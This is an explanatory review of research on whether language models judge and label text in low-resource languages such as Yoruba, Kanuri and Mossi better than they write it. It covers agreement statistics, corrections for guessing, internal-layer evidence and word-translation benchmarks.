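# Can language models judge text in low-resource languages better than they write it, and can they be trusted to label it?

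## Judging, labelling and writing: what is being compared

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and people then instruct them in ordinary language to write, translate, answer questions or sort documents. Researchers and companies also use them to check text. A model judge scores or compares other texts, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. A model that assigns texts to categories such as topic, sentiment or hate speech does the work of a human annotator. Most of the evidence that models can judge and label well comes from English. People are most tempted to use them this way in languages where native speakers with time to grade or label are hard to find, and models tend to write those languages worst.

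In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) had several models write short sentences in Yoruba, a tonal West African language with more than 40 million speakers, and asked native-speaking linguists to rate them. The linguists rated 68% of the sentences from OpenAI's GPT-4o as grammatical, and 93% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, none of the five models tested scored above 11%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

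In the same month, *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025) tested three models on 50 Yoruba questions with added typing errors. One of the three, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded all the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, comprehension and accuracy. No human evaluated the answers, a gap noted in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers. With errors in 40% of the characters, Gemini's own answers got 4.7 for fluency, against 4.2 for GPT-4o's and 4.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini may have written the best Yoruba, but model judges also tend to overrate text from the same model, and without human ratings nobody can tell which explains its higher score.

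### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data to train models on. It can still have many speakers. Tagalog has about 80 million but a tiny presence on the web. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found that their definitions draw on four things: social and political conditions, people and devices, existing data and tools, and the community's say in what gets built. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers differed on which data they meant. McGiff and Nikolov (2025), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages*, found that some papers class Turkish as low-resource and others do not.

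Two schemes for classifying languages come up often. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text each had, measured in Wikipedia pages, and how many labelled datasets it had in two large catalogues.

| Class | What exists | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
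| 0 | Virtually nothing | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Greenlandic | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Maltese | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Plenty of text, less labelled data than class 5 | Korean, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
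| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The other scheme classifies languages only by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text models train on. Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Beyond English*, call a language high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium from 0.1% to 1%, low from 0.01% to 0.1%, and extremely low below that. By their figures, German (5.9%) is high, Turkish (0.84%) medium, Bengali (0.093%) low and Swahili (0.0077%) extremely low.

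The schemes can classify the same language very differently. The 2026 survey treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, which includes both Yoruba and Indonesian. But *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' command of 30 languages, reports that Indonesian made up 1.10% of a 2026 crawl. That makes it high-resource by the cut-offs of Lai and colleagues, whose own table three years earlier listed it at 0.80%, or medium. Kyrgyz rose from 0.0049% to 0.013% between the same two tables and left the bottom tier. Both schemes also have weaknesses. Crawl shares rely on automatic language identification, which probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, and the six classes predate today's models. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) treats resourcedness as a level that a language can climb, which fits these figures better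 than a fixed label does. A finding about "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages the study included.

### Four activities, and two kinds of judgement

The Yoruba experiment with typing errors involved all four activities that matter here. Each model had to understand a misspelt question and write an answer in Yoruba. Gemini then judged the answer by giving it three scores, and labelled it as either a real attempt or a refusal. McGiff and Nikolov distinguish the first two activities in the usual way. Understanding processes a text to get its meaning or extract information from it, while generation, or writing, produces new sentences for a given meaning.

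Judging and labelling are harder to tell apart. Both end in a number or a single word, often an English one, so neither requires the model to compose a sentence of Yoruba. The 2026 survey separates them by purpose. A judge evaluates another system's output, so its mistakes directly affect conclusions about that system, while an annotator attaches categories to text for later analysis or training. The survey predicts that the two will merge, because labels from models increasingly end up in benchmarks for other models. One practical difference will probably remain, since people who speak no Yoruba can define what counts as a post about football but need Yoruba speakers to define what counts as good Yoruba.

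Judging a text can mean assessing what it says or assessing how well it is written. At the highest rate of typing errors, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.2 out of 5 for fluency but only 1.9 for accuracy, because the model was writing decent sentences in reply to questions it had misread. A model acting as a judge can also be good at one kind of assessment and bad at the other. Burkert and colleagues found models that preserve meaning competently when translating from English into another language and back, yet do little better than chance when asked whether a difficult sentence, written by linguists to trick models, contains a grammatical error.

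Language quality has several aspects, and models may judge some better than others. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares scores from model judges with those from native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. On grammar, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the correctness of the Bashkir itself, the correlation was only 0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero.

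Some studies make these abilities impossible to separate. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained language tutors for ten African languages and had GPT-5.2 grade the tutors' replies on four criteria. One criterion covers both flawless grammar and cultural authenticity, so a low mark could mean a failure of either.

### Better than its own writing, or good enough to replace a person

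A model can judge Yoruba better than it writes it without being able to stand in for a Yoruba speaker, and the reverse is also possible. A model could write acceptable sentences 40% of the time, spot bad ones somewhat more reliably, and still be useless as a grader. A model that wrote and judged equally well, at close to a native speaker's level, would have no gap between the two skills but might make a good annotator.

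The claim that models judge text better than they write it compares a model with itself, so both abilities have to be measured on one scale, which is difficult. When DeRenzi and colleagues asked models for simple sentences of 5 to 15 words, the models could use constructions they handle well, but a model judging text has to deal with whatever sentences it is given. GPT-4o wrote grammatical Yoruba 68% of the time. If it had also sorted other people's sentences into good and bad with 80% accuracy, we could conclude almost nothing from the 12-point difference.

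The claim that a model can replace human labellers should be tested against how well two native speakers agree with each other, which can be surprisingly little. DeRenzi and colleagues had ten native-speaking linguists rate 400 model-written Kanuri sentences for naturalness. For the sentences from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the raters disagreed so much that even the average of all ten had poor reliability, below 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model's failure to match any one of those linguists would therefore be weak evidence against it.

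How accurate a judge or labeller needs to be also depends on the job. A judge that is too generous to five systems can still rank them correctly if it is equally generous to all of them. When the job is deciding whether to take down one person's post, a wrong label makes the decision wrong. A count can still be useful when some labels are wrong, because a researcher who knows the labeller's error rates can correct the total.

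### What guessing does to a score

In tests of understanding, a model mostly chooses from given options (recognition tests), while in tests of writing it has to produce the answer unaided (production tests). This difference in format alone produces a gap in scores. Suppose a model knows the right plural for 40 nouns out of 100 and has no idea about the rest. It scores 40% when it has to write the plurals. When it has to choose between the right plural and a wrong one, it also gets half of the other 60 right by blind guessing, so it scores 70% with the same knowledge.

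If k is the share the model knows, then

choice accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

and, working backwards, k = 2 × choice accuracy − 1. With four options instead of two, one guess in four succeeds, and the same model would score 55%.

The false gap is (1 − k)/2, so it is widest where the model knows least. It is 5 points for a model that knows 90% of the forms and 45 points for one that knows 10%. If we plot raw scores for low-resource languages, recognition's lead over production will therefore seem to grow as the available data shrinks. We would expect this pattern if models understood languages they could not write, but it would appear even if they did not.

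The formula assumes that a model either has the knowledge to answer or picks at random. Real models often have partial knowledge, and may reject a wrong plural because its ending looks odd without being able to supply the right one. Suppose the model above had scored 80% on the two-way choice. The formula would then put its knowledge at 60%, against 40% on the writing test, and the remaining 20-point gap would be evidence that the model could recognise more than it could produce. A production test can also understate what a model can write by marking a legitimate spelling variant as wrong, and correcting for guessing will not fix that.

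Yes-or-no tests have a cruder version of the problem. Burkert and colleagues give models 100 sentences per language, half of which contain a grammatical error, so a model that always answers "no error" gets 50% right. The researchers therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares a model's answers with the true ones on a scale from −1 to 1. By convention, the coefficient is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

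### Agreement beyond chance

Few real collections of text split evenly into good and bad. Suppose a native speaker reads 100 Yoruba texts and finds 90 of them acceptable, and a model judge accepts all 100. A paper could accurately report 90% agreement even though the judge caught none of the 10 bad texts.

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, subtracts the agreement they would reach if each gave out verdicts at their usual rate without looking at the texts:

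kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The speaker accepts 90% of texts and the judge accepts all of them, so by chance they would both accept 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of texts and both reject 0.1 × 0 = 0%. Expected agreement is therefore 90%. Observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. A judge that catches 8 of the 10 bad texts and wrongly rejects 6 of the 90 good ones has only slightly higher raw agreement, at 92%, but its kappa is 0.62.

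The same pattern appears in real data. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with a human annotator on 1,238 model-written answers. On one content criterion, the two gave identical scores 59.8% of the time and came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time, but weighted kappa, a variant that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.11. The annotator gave almost every answer zero, for an average of 0.05, while the judge's average was 0.57. On language quality, the two matched exactly 90.9% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. Some of that agreement may be due to a rule that empty answers scored zero on both sides. Still, the judge did far better here on language than on content, the opposite of what one might expect from Burkert and colleagues.

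On another criterion in the same comparison, the judge ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the annotator (a rank correlation of 0.88) but scored them about twice as high on average, and kappa was 0.26. Such a judge might be good enough for ranking models, but its scores would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how good the answers were.

Kappa changes with the mix of good and bad texts, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. If half the texts in a collection were bad, the judge that caught 8 bad texts in 10 would see its raw agreement fall to 87% and its kappa rise to 0.73. Kappas from collections with different mixes are therefore not directly comparable. Reporting sensitivity (the share of bad texts the judge catches, here 80%) and specificity (the share of good texts it does not flag, here 93%) also helps, because they describe the judge's errors separately from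 the mix.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa works for any number, provided every text gets the same number of verdicts. Fleiss' kappa averages the share of annotator pairs that agree on each text, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each category is used overall. The verdicts can all come from a single model. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, treated one judge's verdicts in 25 languages as if they came from separate annotators, and found an average kappa of about 0.3. This measures only the judge's consistency across languages, and a judge could be perfectly consistent while being wrong in all of them.

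Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, and on a graded scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Both features suit languages in which a project may find only a few qualified speakers, none of whom has time to read everything.

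## Why judging might be easier than writing, and how that holds up in English

People usually understand more of a language than they can say. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 children in which understanding came before speech and went further. Language models might show the same pattern, and there is also a case for expecting this that does not rely on the analogy with children.

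### One verdict against a long chain of words

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can make a mistake at each one. In the test by DeRenzi and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote grammatical Yoruba sentences 68% of the time. If those sentences averaged ten words and each word had the same independent chance of being wrong, the model got about 96 words in 100 right, and only one 50-word paragraph in seven would be free of errors. Judging a text "acceptable" or "not acceptable" takes a single choice between two options, so errors can't build up in the same way.

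This calculation somewhat overstates how much easier judging is. To approve the paragraph correctly, a judge has to notice a wrong word wherever it falls, so it also makes many small decisions, even though it outputs only one. Judging is still easier in one way, because the judge only needs to know that a form is wrong, while the writer needs to know which form is right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the argument a precise form. Producing a valid text, they reason, implicitly means answering "is this valid?" about every candidate text. They turn any language model into a judge with a simple rule: the model approves a text if it assigns that text a probability above a fixed threshold. They then imagine testing this judge on an even mix of valid texts and randomly drawn errors, and prove that

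writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − d

where V and E are the numbers of valid and invalid texts that look plausible, and d measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with real frequencies. The last two terms are small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right and when training has fitted the model well to its data.

The factor of two corrects for guessing in a two-way choice. If a model misjudges 20% of the texts, the theorem implies that at most about 60% of what it writes can be valid, which is also its score as a judge after correcting for guessing. So after that correction a model cannot write better than it judges, but the theorem does not show whether it judges better than it writes.

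It also describes a judge that few people use. People who want a grade normally ask the model for one, and its answer may not match its probabilities. Randomly drawn errors are also easier to spot than another language model's fluent mistakes. The bound is tight only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which pretraining encourages but post-training may undo.

A second formal result suggests that judging can instead be harder than writing. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a learner that sees only correct examples. Earlier work had proved that such a learner can always learn to produce new valid examples. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting whether someone else's output contains errors is as hard as working out exactly which language the examples came from, which is impossible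 for most collections of possible languages. Here "language" means any set of valid statements, but the idea carries over to Yoruba. Someone who has read thousands of good Yoruba sentences, and has never seen a mistake marked, can write safely by staying close to the patterns they know, but they cannot tell whether an unfamiliar construction in another person's text is an error or correct Yoruba they have not come across.

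The two results are compatible because they assume different writing tasks. In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, the writer has to reproduce the whole range of the language in the right proportions. Karbasi and colleagues compare detection with a writer that can keep to any part of the language, however narrow. The short, simple sentences in DeRenzi and colleagues' test are closer to the second kind of writing.

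Karbasi and colleagues also prove that detection becomes possible for every collection the theorem covers when labelled examples of wrong output are available. Such examples are scarce in low-resource languages, where nearly all of the little text that exists was meant to be correct. Datasets of sentences marked as wrong are mostly in English and a few other large languages.

### Why the gap might be wider in low-resource languages

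If judging is somewhat easier than writing in every language, there are several reasons to expect a larger difference in languages with little data. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) offer three of them to explain why models translate out of Romansh much better than into it. They call all three speculative.

One reason judging might be easier is transfer from related languages. A person who reads Spanish can follow much of a Galician newspaper but could not write for it. A model may likewise fill gaps in its knowledge of a small language with what it knows of a bigger relative, which probably helps it read more than it helps it write. But following a text is different from judging how well it is written. A Spanish reader will easily understand a Galician sentence in which one verb has a Spanish ending, and may well miss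 the error. Transfer is therefore a better reason to trust a model with topic labels than with grammar grades.

Another possible reason is the lack of a single standard. Some small languages, such as Romansh, have several written forms, and a writer has to choose one while a reader can cope with any of them. Vamvas and colleagues think this reason matters most in the case they studied. The lack of a standard also makes judging harder, because a judge may mark a legitimate regional spelling as an error or approve a mixture of varieties that nobody writes.

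The third concerns tokens. Developers build a model's vocabulary mostly from the languages that dominate its training text, so common English words tend to get a token each, while words in rarer languages break into pieces and take more predictions to write. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, a 20-word sentence has no errors 74% of the time at 1.5 tokens per word and 45% of the time at four. This calculation exaggerates the effect, since the later pieces of a word are often obvious after the first. Splitting words can also make judging harder, because a judge has to read the same pieces.

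A fourth explanation has been tested most directly. On this view, models do much of their processing in an internal form that resembles English, and fail at the last step, when they have to put the result into the target language. A judge that answers with a number or an English word would skip that step.

### Evidence from inside the models

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is used to predict the next token. The logit lens applies the final decoding step to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have written if it had stopped there. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. When they prompted a model to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers decoded to the English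 word "flower". In the largest, 80-layer version, the first 40 layers decoded to nothing recognisable during translation into Chinese. Layers 41 to 70 decoded mostly to English words, and only the last ten decoded mostly to Chinese.

Wendler and colleagues found that most of the signal in the model's middle layers corresponds to no word in any language. They therefore describe a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, rather than translation into English and back. The detour through English was weaker where the target word had its own token, which suggests that the token explanation and the English explanation overlap. The languages they tested, Chinese, French, German and Russian, all have plenty of data.

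Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, applied the method to smaller languages. They had two models with 8 billion parameters each, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, translate single words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 target languages, for 108 language pairs. If a layer before the last produced the right word in any language other than the source, they counted the concept as found. If the final output was then wrong, they attributed the failure to the last step. By this measure, the last step caused more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and in 78% for Llama-3.1. It caused 91% of Llama-3.1's failures from Spanish into Marathi.

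English was the most common language among the correct intermediate words, but it made up only 31% of them in Aya-23 and 49% in Llama-3.1. The rest were spread over other, mostly high-resource languages. Aya-23 found the right concept 33 percentage points more often when translating Spanish into English than into Amharic, so the target language caused some failures before the last step.

The method probably overstates the barrier because the intermediate stage has more chances to succeed. It succeeds if any of several layers gives a match in any of 35 languages, while the final output has one attempt in one language. Bafna and colleagues also repeated four of the pairs with a version of Llama-3.1 almost nine times larger. The larger model found the concept about as often as the small one but got the final word right more often, so the barrier was smaller, though still large.

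Telugu was an exception. Aya-23 found the concept 85% of the time on average when the input words were Spanish, but only 25% of the time when they were Telugu. The last step accounted for just 18% of its failures with Telugu words, because the model usually failed earlier, at identifying what the words meant.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, found the same kind of failure in a much harder task. They gave mathematics and science questions in ten languages to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 96.5% of the easiest mathematics questions correctly in English and 29.3% in Swahili. When they started the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question, the Swahili score rose to 88.0%. When they instead took the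 answer directly from the model's (mostly English) reasoning and ignored its final reply in Swahili, the score rose only from 29.3% to 31.7%. Across their datasets, failures of understanding explained most of the gap between languages, and failures in writing the reply explained very little.

The reply to a mathematics question is mostly a number, though, so the model had to write hardly any Swahili. Each study found failures where it had put the low-resource language, which was mainly in the output for Bafna and colleagues and in the input for Kang and colleagues. I don't think the two studies contradict each other, because a model weak in a language can fail wherever it has to use it. A model judging Swahili text is in the position that Kang and colleagues tested, since it reads Swahili and answers with a number. If it misreads the text, not having to write Swahili will not help.

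*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, by Qian and Scherrer (2026), tests the token explanation across 15 models and 22 language pairs. Their measure, the Token Activation Rate, is the share of a model's token vocabulary that appears when its tokeniser splits up a sample of text in a language. The Arabic sample, for example, used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one Qwen model, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had very low rates in nearly all the models. The correlation between this rate and an automatic score of translation quality ranged from 0.32 to 0.72, and was weakest for the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.2, by far the largest model with a published size. Reasoning models tended to produce more reasoning tokens when translating into languages with low rates, but this improved the translations of only some models.

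Despite its name, the measure depends only on the tokeniser and the sample of text, not on what the model writes. A low rate shows that the tokeniser has few pieces for the language, which usually also means that the model saw little of it, so the two causes are hard to separate. The weak pairs included translation from Khmer into English as well as into Tamil and Hebrew, which suggests that whatever a low rate reflects can harm reading as well as writing.

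### Judging against writing where data are plentiful

English is a cleaner test of whether judging is easier than writing, because models have seen enough of it that ignorance of the language doesn't confuse the result. An early test seemed to show the opposite. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 English datasets as both free-answer and multiple-choice questions. People recruited online judged the free answers and did the multiple-choice version themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat humans at writing answers but lost to them at choosing.

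*The Generative AI Paradox* compares models with people, claiming that a person who wrote as well as GPT-4 would choose better than GPT-4 does. That can be true even of a model that chooses better than it writes. The more worrying result for model judges is that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how subtle the errors in the wrong options were. On a news summarisation dataset, it picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, which is worse than random picking among four options. People's accuracy stayed high. Both models tested are now several generations old, but anyone testing a judge still has to report how subtle the errors are.

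*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares how accurately two models answered questions about a passage they were shown with how accurately they then judged their own answers. On three of four question-answering benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. If a model approves all of its own answers, its verdicts are exactly as accurate as its answers, so a judge less accurate than that does worse than one that approves everything. Consider a judge that catches half of the wrong answers and rejects a tenth of the right ones. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, its verdicts are right 86% of the time (out of 100 answers, it approves 81 right ones and catches 5 wrong ones), and it seems to judge worse than it answers.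 If the model answers only 40% correctly, its verdicts are right 66% of the time, and it seems to judge much better than it answers, even though its skill as a judge is the same. MuSiQue may be an exception only because its questions are hard. For the same reason, a model will tend to look like a better judge than writer in any language it writes badly.

Bandyopadhyay also has evidence that judging itself went wrong. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to how much a model uses each part of its input. While judging, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention than while answering, and they barely attended to the answer under review. This is at least consistent with judges that approve answers by default. After further training, models trained to answer accepted too many answers as judges, and models trained to judge became worse at answering.

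Sieker and Zarrieß found the opposite in many of the 14 models they tested. They studied pragmatics, the part of language that depends on context and shared assumptions, with two tasks in German and one in English. In the first, a question contains a false assumption, and the model should challenge it. Mistral-7B, a small model, did so 2% of the time on one dataset, but it was right just over 30% of the time when judging whether other replies had challenged the assumption. That gain is unimpressive because blind guessing among the judge's three labels would score about a third, and its prompt included the false assumption, which the writer had to notice unaided.

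Their second task makes a fairer comparison. Models had to complete a German sentence with one of two given words, as one might choose between "the sun" and "a sun", or judge whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Both versions are two-way choices, so guessing cannot explain a difference in accuracy. Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate at judging than at completing. But OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every sentence correctly and were 14 and 18 points less accurate at judging. The English task tested whether models could tell which conclusions follow from a set of statements. The small Llama and OLMo models judged better than they wrote, while GPT-4.1 wrote 28 points better than it judged. GPT-5 was perfect or nearly perfect at both.

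If judging and writing drew on the same knowledge, a model should write best on the items it judges correctly, but often it did not. GPT-4o completed 64% of the German sentences correctly when it had judged the item correctly, and 100% when it had judged the item wrongly. On one of the false-assumption datasets the link was strong, with 97% for items judged correctly and 3% for items judged wrongly. Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that nobody should infer one ability from the other without testing both.

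### Do better writers make better judges?

People often choose as a judge the model that does best on other tasks. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether that works, using 11 models and 21 tasks covering mathematics, exam questions and open-ended dialogue. Each model answered questions itself and also judged answers from three other models. Models that answered better generally judged better, but the relation was weak on individual questions. There, whether a judge reached the right verdict depended more on whether the answer being judged was correct than on whether the judge could have answered the question.

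The reason is that the judges approved too many answers. On average, each of the 11 approved between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were right. A judge that approves too readily will score well on correct answers even if it knows little. Lin and colleagues partly fixed this by having the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as a reference, which raised the correlation between answering and judging by 0.35 on average. This seems sensible for mathematics, but it would be risky for grading Yoruba prose, because the model could end up grading other text against a reference that contains its own errors.

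Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, think a model may be able to judge text even when its stated verdicts are poor. They hypothesize that evaluating a text needs much less capacity than producing one. They had Llama-3-8B answer mathematics and science questions and DeepSeek-V3 score the answers on five criteria, including logic and fluency. Small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then read the same answers. The small models did badly when asked directly for scores, but simple classifiers trained on their internal activations came much closer to DeepSeek's scores, usually with fewer than 100 examples for each score.

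DeepSeek's scores served as the correct answers, so the classifiers learned to imitate another model and may have picked up its biases along with its judgement. They also learned from bad answers labelled as bad, which is what makes detection possible in the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues. The experiment therefore supports a judge that needs some labelled examples, and for Yoruba somebody who knows the language would have to check those examples.

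### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as writing. Answering a question about a passage often means copying a phrase from it, so strong models rarely fail and judging can hardly score higher. Challenging a false assumption in a question requires the model to notice it, which small models rarely do unprompted. The advantage of judging also shrinks or reverses in stronger models, because their writing scores are nearly perfect, while as judges they still approve too many answers and sometimes fail to follow instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, gave a readable verdict on only 5% of the items in the English reasoning task, so its very low score there is almost no evidence of how well it judges.

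How hard errors are to spot also depends on where they come from. Random errors and off-topic summaries are easy to spot, but a model reviewing its own answer has to find mistakes it just failed to avoid. Judging Yoruba written by another model is somewhere between the two in difficulty, and probably closer to self-review than it seems, since models trained on the same scarce text are likely to make the same mistakes.

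Apart from the German word choices, these experiments mainly tested whether a model could recognise a correct answer, a sound inference or a suitable reply. None tested whether it could recognise good English, and current models write English too well to leave much of a gap between judging the language and writing it. There is far more room for such a gap in low-resource languages, where models often write badly. However, Kang and colleagues found that models also misread the question in these languages.

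## Tests that ask for the same word or form both ways

The simplest way to find out whether a model understands more of a language than it can write is to ask it what a word means, and also ask it which word has that meaning. Few researchers have done this. As Sieker and Zarrieß point out, most studies test models only as listeners, which classify or rate text that somebody else produced. In *Make Every Letter Count* (2025), for example, models matched Bavarian words with standard German ones and translated them into standard German, but never had to write Bavarian. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) has more than 600,000 Arabic items that test only writing. The model has to produce a particular inflected form of a word, and strong models still struggle with rare forms and with words that carry attached pronouns or prepositions, even though Arabic has plenty of data. Neither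 study can measure the gap between understanding and writing, because each tests only one of them.

### Single words in 2,746 languages

Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, tested both understanding and writing in more languages than any earlier benchmark. They took translation into English as a sign that a model understands a word, and translation from English as a sign that it can write one. For example, a model might have to translate Malay *ujan* as "rain", or "attacked" as Afrikaans *aangeval*. The model gets no options to choose from, so these scores need no correction for guessing.

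Chang and Bafna used dictionaries to test single words in 2,746 languages. Three other tasks provide more context but cover fewer languages. In the first, the model translates one word shown in a sentence. In the second, it is given a sentence and the beginning of its translation, and is scored on the probability it assigns to the correct next word. In the third, it translates the whole sentence and is scored on how many words of a reference translation appear in its output, in any order.

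| Task | Languages | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a single word | 2,746 | 7% | 2% |
| Translate a word shown in a sentence | 525 | 17% | 6% |
| Probability of the next word of a translation | 211 | 30% | 8% |
| Words right in a translated sentence | 211 | 42% | 20% |

These scores are averages over six open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and current models would probably score higher. The tasks use different languages and words, so the rows are not comparable. Within each row, the average score for understanding is two to four times as high as the one for writing. Understanding also scored higher in 23 of the 24 pairs of scores for individual models. The exception is BLOOMZ, which got 1% of the words right when translating sentences into English and 4% in the other direction. It often copied the sentence instead of translating it.

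The two directions are scored slightly differently. Into English, Chang and Bafna accept synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. Their dictionary translates Dutch *smerig* as "dirty", "soiled" or "squalid", but "disgusting" also counts. They had no such database for low-resource languages, so a model gets no credit for a correct synonym missing from the dictionary, which widens the gap between the two directions.

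Another scoring rule narrows the gap. When a model translates an English word into Spanish, any Spanish translation in the dictionary is correct, and the answer counts as a success for every Spanish word listed under that English word. A model that always writes the most common word for "big" therefore gets credit for rarer words it may not know. This raises scores most in languages with large dictionaries, which may be why Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% from English into Spanish and only 50% from Spanish into English.

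The bigger problem is that translating into English rewards a knowledge of English. A model can often predict the next word of an English sentence from the words before it, whether or not it understood the original. Chang and Bafna included Google's Gemma 2B as a control because its training was mainly in English. When it translated from Mossi, the most widely spoken language of Burkina Faso, it got 31% of the English words right, presumably thanks to common words and to names that are the same in both languages. When it translated into Mossi, it got 14% right. Aya-101, which was trained on 101 languages, got 34% right from Mossi and 14% into it. The gap between the two directions is therefore 20 points for Aya-101 and 17 points for a model that presumably knows no Mossi. The sentence tasks in the table must overstate understanding for the same reason, at least in languages like Mossi.

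### How the gap changes with the amount of data

Chang and Bafna measured a language's resources by its number of Wikipedia pages. Models' scores rise roughly with the logarithm of that number. Scores are poor in most low-resource languages, improve most in the middle of the range, and gain little from more data at the top. Chang and Bafna also predicted a model's score in a language using decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple splits. On average, the direction of translation was the most useful predictor, ahead of whether the model's developers officially support the language and how much data the language has.

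They did not plot the gap itself against the amount of data, but they gave full results for 22 languages. In sentence translation, Aya-101's widest gaps are mostly in languages it reads fairly well and can hardly write. It got 88% of words right when translating from Spanish and 57% when translating into it. The figures were 66% and 11% for Turkmen, and 66% and 4% for Awadhi, a language of northern India close to Hindi. Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, had one of the smallest gaps, with 19% and 10%.

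Turkmen and Awadhi each have a much larger relative, Turkish and Hindi respectively. This fits the idea that transfer from related languages helps a model more with reading than with writing. Aya-101 translated 42% of single words correctly from Awadhi but none into Awadhi, where it may have answered in Hindi.

Not every small language shows a gap. Aya-101, whose 101 languages include Somali, translated 22% of single words correctly into Somali and only 8% out of it. It translated single words better from English than into English in 10 of the 22 languages. Some of this may come from the generous credit for dictionary synonyms. The results still suggest that a model with some deliberate training in a language may have little or no gap on single words.

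In the lowest-scoring languages, both scores approach zero. The six models correctly translated between 0% and 5.4% of single Mossi words into English, and between 0% and 1.3% from English. Chang and Bafna tested at most 300 words per language, so the best score into English amounts to at most about 16 words. That is about four times the best score from English, but a model that knows 16 words in 300 can't grade a Mossi text or write one. The average of 7% over 2,746 languages suggests that most of them are closer to Mossi than to Turkmen, at least for models of this size.

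### The dialect of Mainz

In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the dialect spoken in the city of Mainz. The dialect's closest relative, standard German, is one of the best-resourced languages in the world. They digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect and extracted 2,351 words with definitions in standard German. They asked twelve open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, to define 1,851 of these words. In a separate test, they gave the models the definitions and asked for the words.

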